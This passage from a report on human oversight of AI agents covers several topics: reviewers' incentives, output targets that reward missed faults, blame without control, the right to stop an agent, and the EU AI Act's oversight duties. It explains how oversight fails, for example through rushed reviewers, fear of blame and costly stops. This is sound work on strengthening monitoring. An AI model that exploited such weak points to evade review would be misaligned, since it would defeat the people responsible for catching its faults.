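The tutors' main worry was that their comments led nowhere, and a single change to the assistant did not resolve that worry. Marta's team could send reviewers a short note each month about what came of their corrections. It could report, for example, that reviewers corrected 14 wrong deadlines, an engineer changed the source the agent takes deadlines from, and reviewers have found two wrong ones since. Most of the work is in reading the corrections and acting on them. If nobody does this, the note will confirm the reviewers' suspicion that their corrections lead nowhere.

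Telling Marta that the agent has improved has a drawback, because she learns that faults are now rarer, and people look less hard for rare faults. The note should therefore also mention the kinds of fault that have not become less common.

### Targets, blame and the power to stop an agent

Managers can undo all of this by setting an output target, because it rewards reviewers who miss faults. Suppose the target is ninety replies in six hours, and Marta needs four minutes to approve a sound reply and nine to send back a faulty one with an explanation. Ninety approvals would fill the six hours. Each fault she catches puts her five minutes behind, so on a day with six catches she finishes half an hour late, while a colleague who misses all six finishes on time.

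Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing targets like this and rewarding good oversight. It would be better to limit how many replies Marta receives and count the time she spends on rejections as part of her job than to give her extra credit for each rejection, which she could earn by rejecting sound replies. The recommendation is based on reasoning about incentives, but the finding that patent examiners searched less when they had less time is consistent with it.

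Mitchell and colleagues also advise against assigning reviewers who benefit from approving the work. This advice is hard to follow when a developer supervises her own agents and wants to ship the feature, but a colleague can at least decide whether to approve the few changes that could do serious damage.

#### Blame without control

Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it, which creates an illusion of human control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The company can blame the reviewer who clicked "approve", even though she could not have read everything she approved.

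By Marta's own figures, a single miss proves little. If 2% of the ninety replies she reviews each day are faulty and she catches 70% of the faults, she will miss about one every two days even when she works as well as she normally does. When one of those misses causes a complaint, her manager learns more by asking whether she had the time, information and authority to stop the faulty reply than by asking why she was careless.

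Fear of blame can also keep people from reporting errors. In a 1996 study of hospital nursing units, Amy Edmondson found that units with better leadership recorded more drug errors, apparently because nurses there were more willing to report them. A reviewer who expects punishment has a similar reason not to mention doubts about something she approved, even if there is still time to reverse it.

Support from a manager can be ordinary. One of the tutors, for example, referred some decisions to the teaching assistants. Marta likewise needs a named person who will help her with doubtful cases the same day and back her when a careful decision delays the reply to a customer.

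#### The right to stop

Reviewers also need to be able to stop an agent without first asking permission. According to Gaube and colleagues, intervening, which can mean halting a process, requires understanding when to act and having enough control to do so. A stop button provides only the control. If a developer does not know whether halting a half-finished database change will leave the shop unable to take orders, she may let it continue.

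The team should therefore decide in advance which work the agent undoes after a stop, who restarts it, and how long customers can wait. It should also accept some unnecessary stops. If an unnecessary stop costs $200 and the harm that a stop would prevent costs $10,000, stopping saves money on average whenever the chance of harm exceeds 2%. At that threshold, about 49 of every 50 stops would be unnecessary. If a manager criticises reviewers for each of these, they will learn to wait too long before stopping the agent.

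### What the law requires

The EU AI Act's oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that mark exams, select job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that writes code for a web shop would not normally be high-risk.

Article 14 mainly concerns the companies that build such systems. These companies must design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. An overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and interpret its output correctly. She must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar control.

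Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The organisations must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before introducing such a system at work.

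Neither article sets a minimum catch rate or a maximum number of reviews per hour. Still, a company would struggle to show that it gave Marta "necessary support" if she had ten seconds per decision to meet her target.

The 2024 text of the Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk uses, and 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. An auditor should check the current text before relying on either set.

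Workplace safety law addresses reviewers' mental load more directly, and it also covers people who review low-risk agents. A 1989 EU directive makes employers responsible for workers' health and safety "in every aspect related to the work". They must also adapt work to the individual, particularly to relieve monotony and the effects of a fixed pace. A 1990 directive on screen work requires employers to assess workstations for problems of mental stress and to provide breaks or changes of activity. Member states apply both directives through their own laws. British employers must also assess the risk of stress at work, while the United States has no specific federal safety standard for it.

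These laws protect the reviewer's health, regardless of how many faults she catches. An employer could comply by shortening the review queue and adding breaks, and the reviewer could still miss most of the agent's faults. Records of workload and fatigue are therefore useful to a safety inspector, but an auditor assessing whether oversight is effective also needs to know how many deliberately planted faults the reviewer catches.
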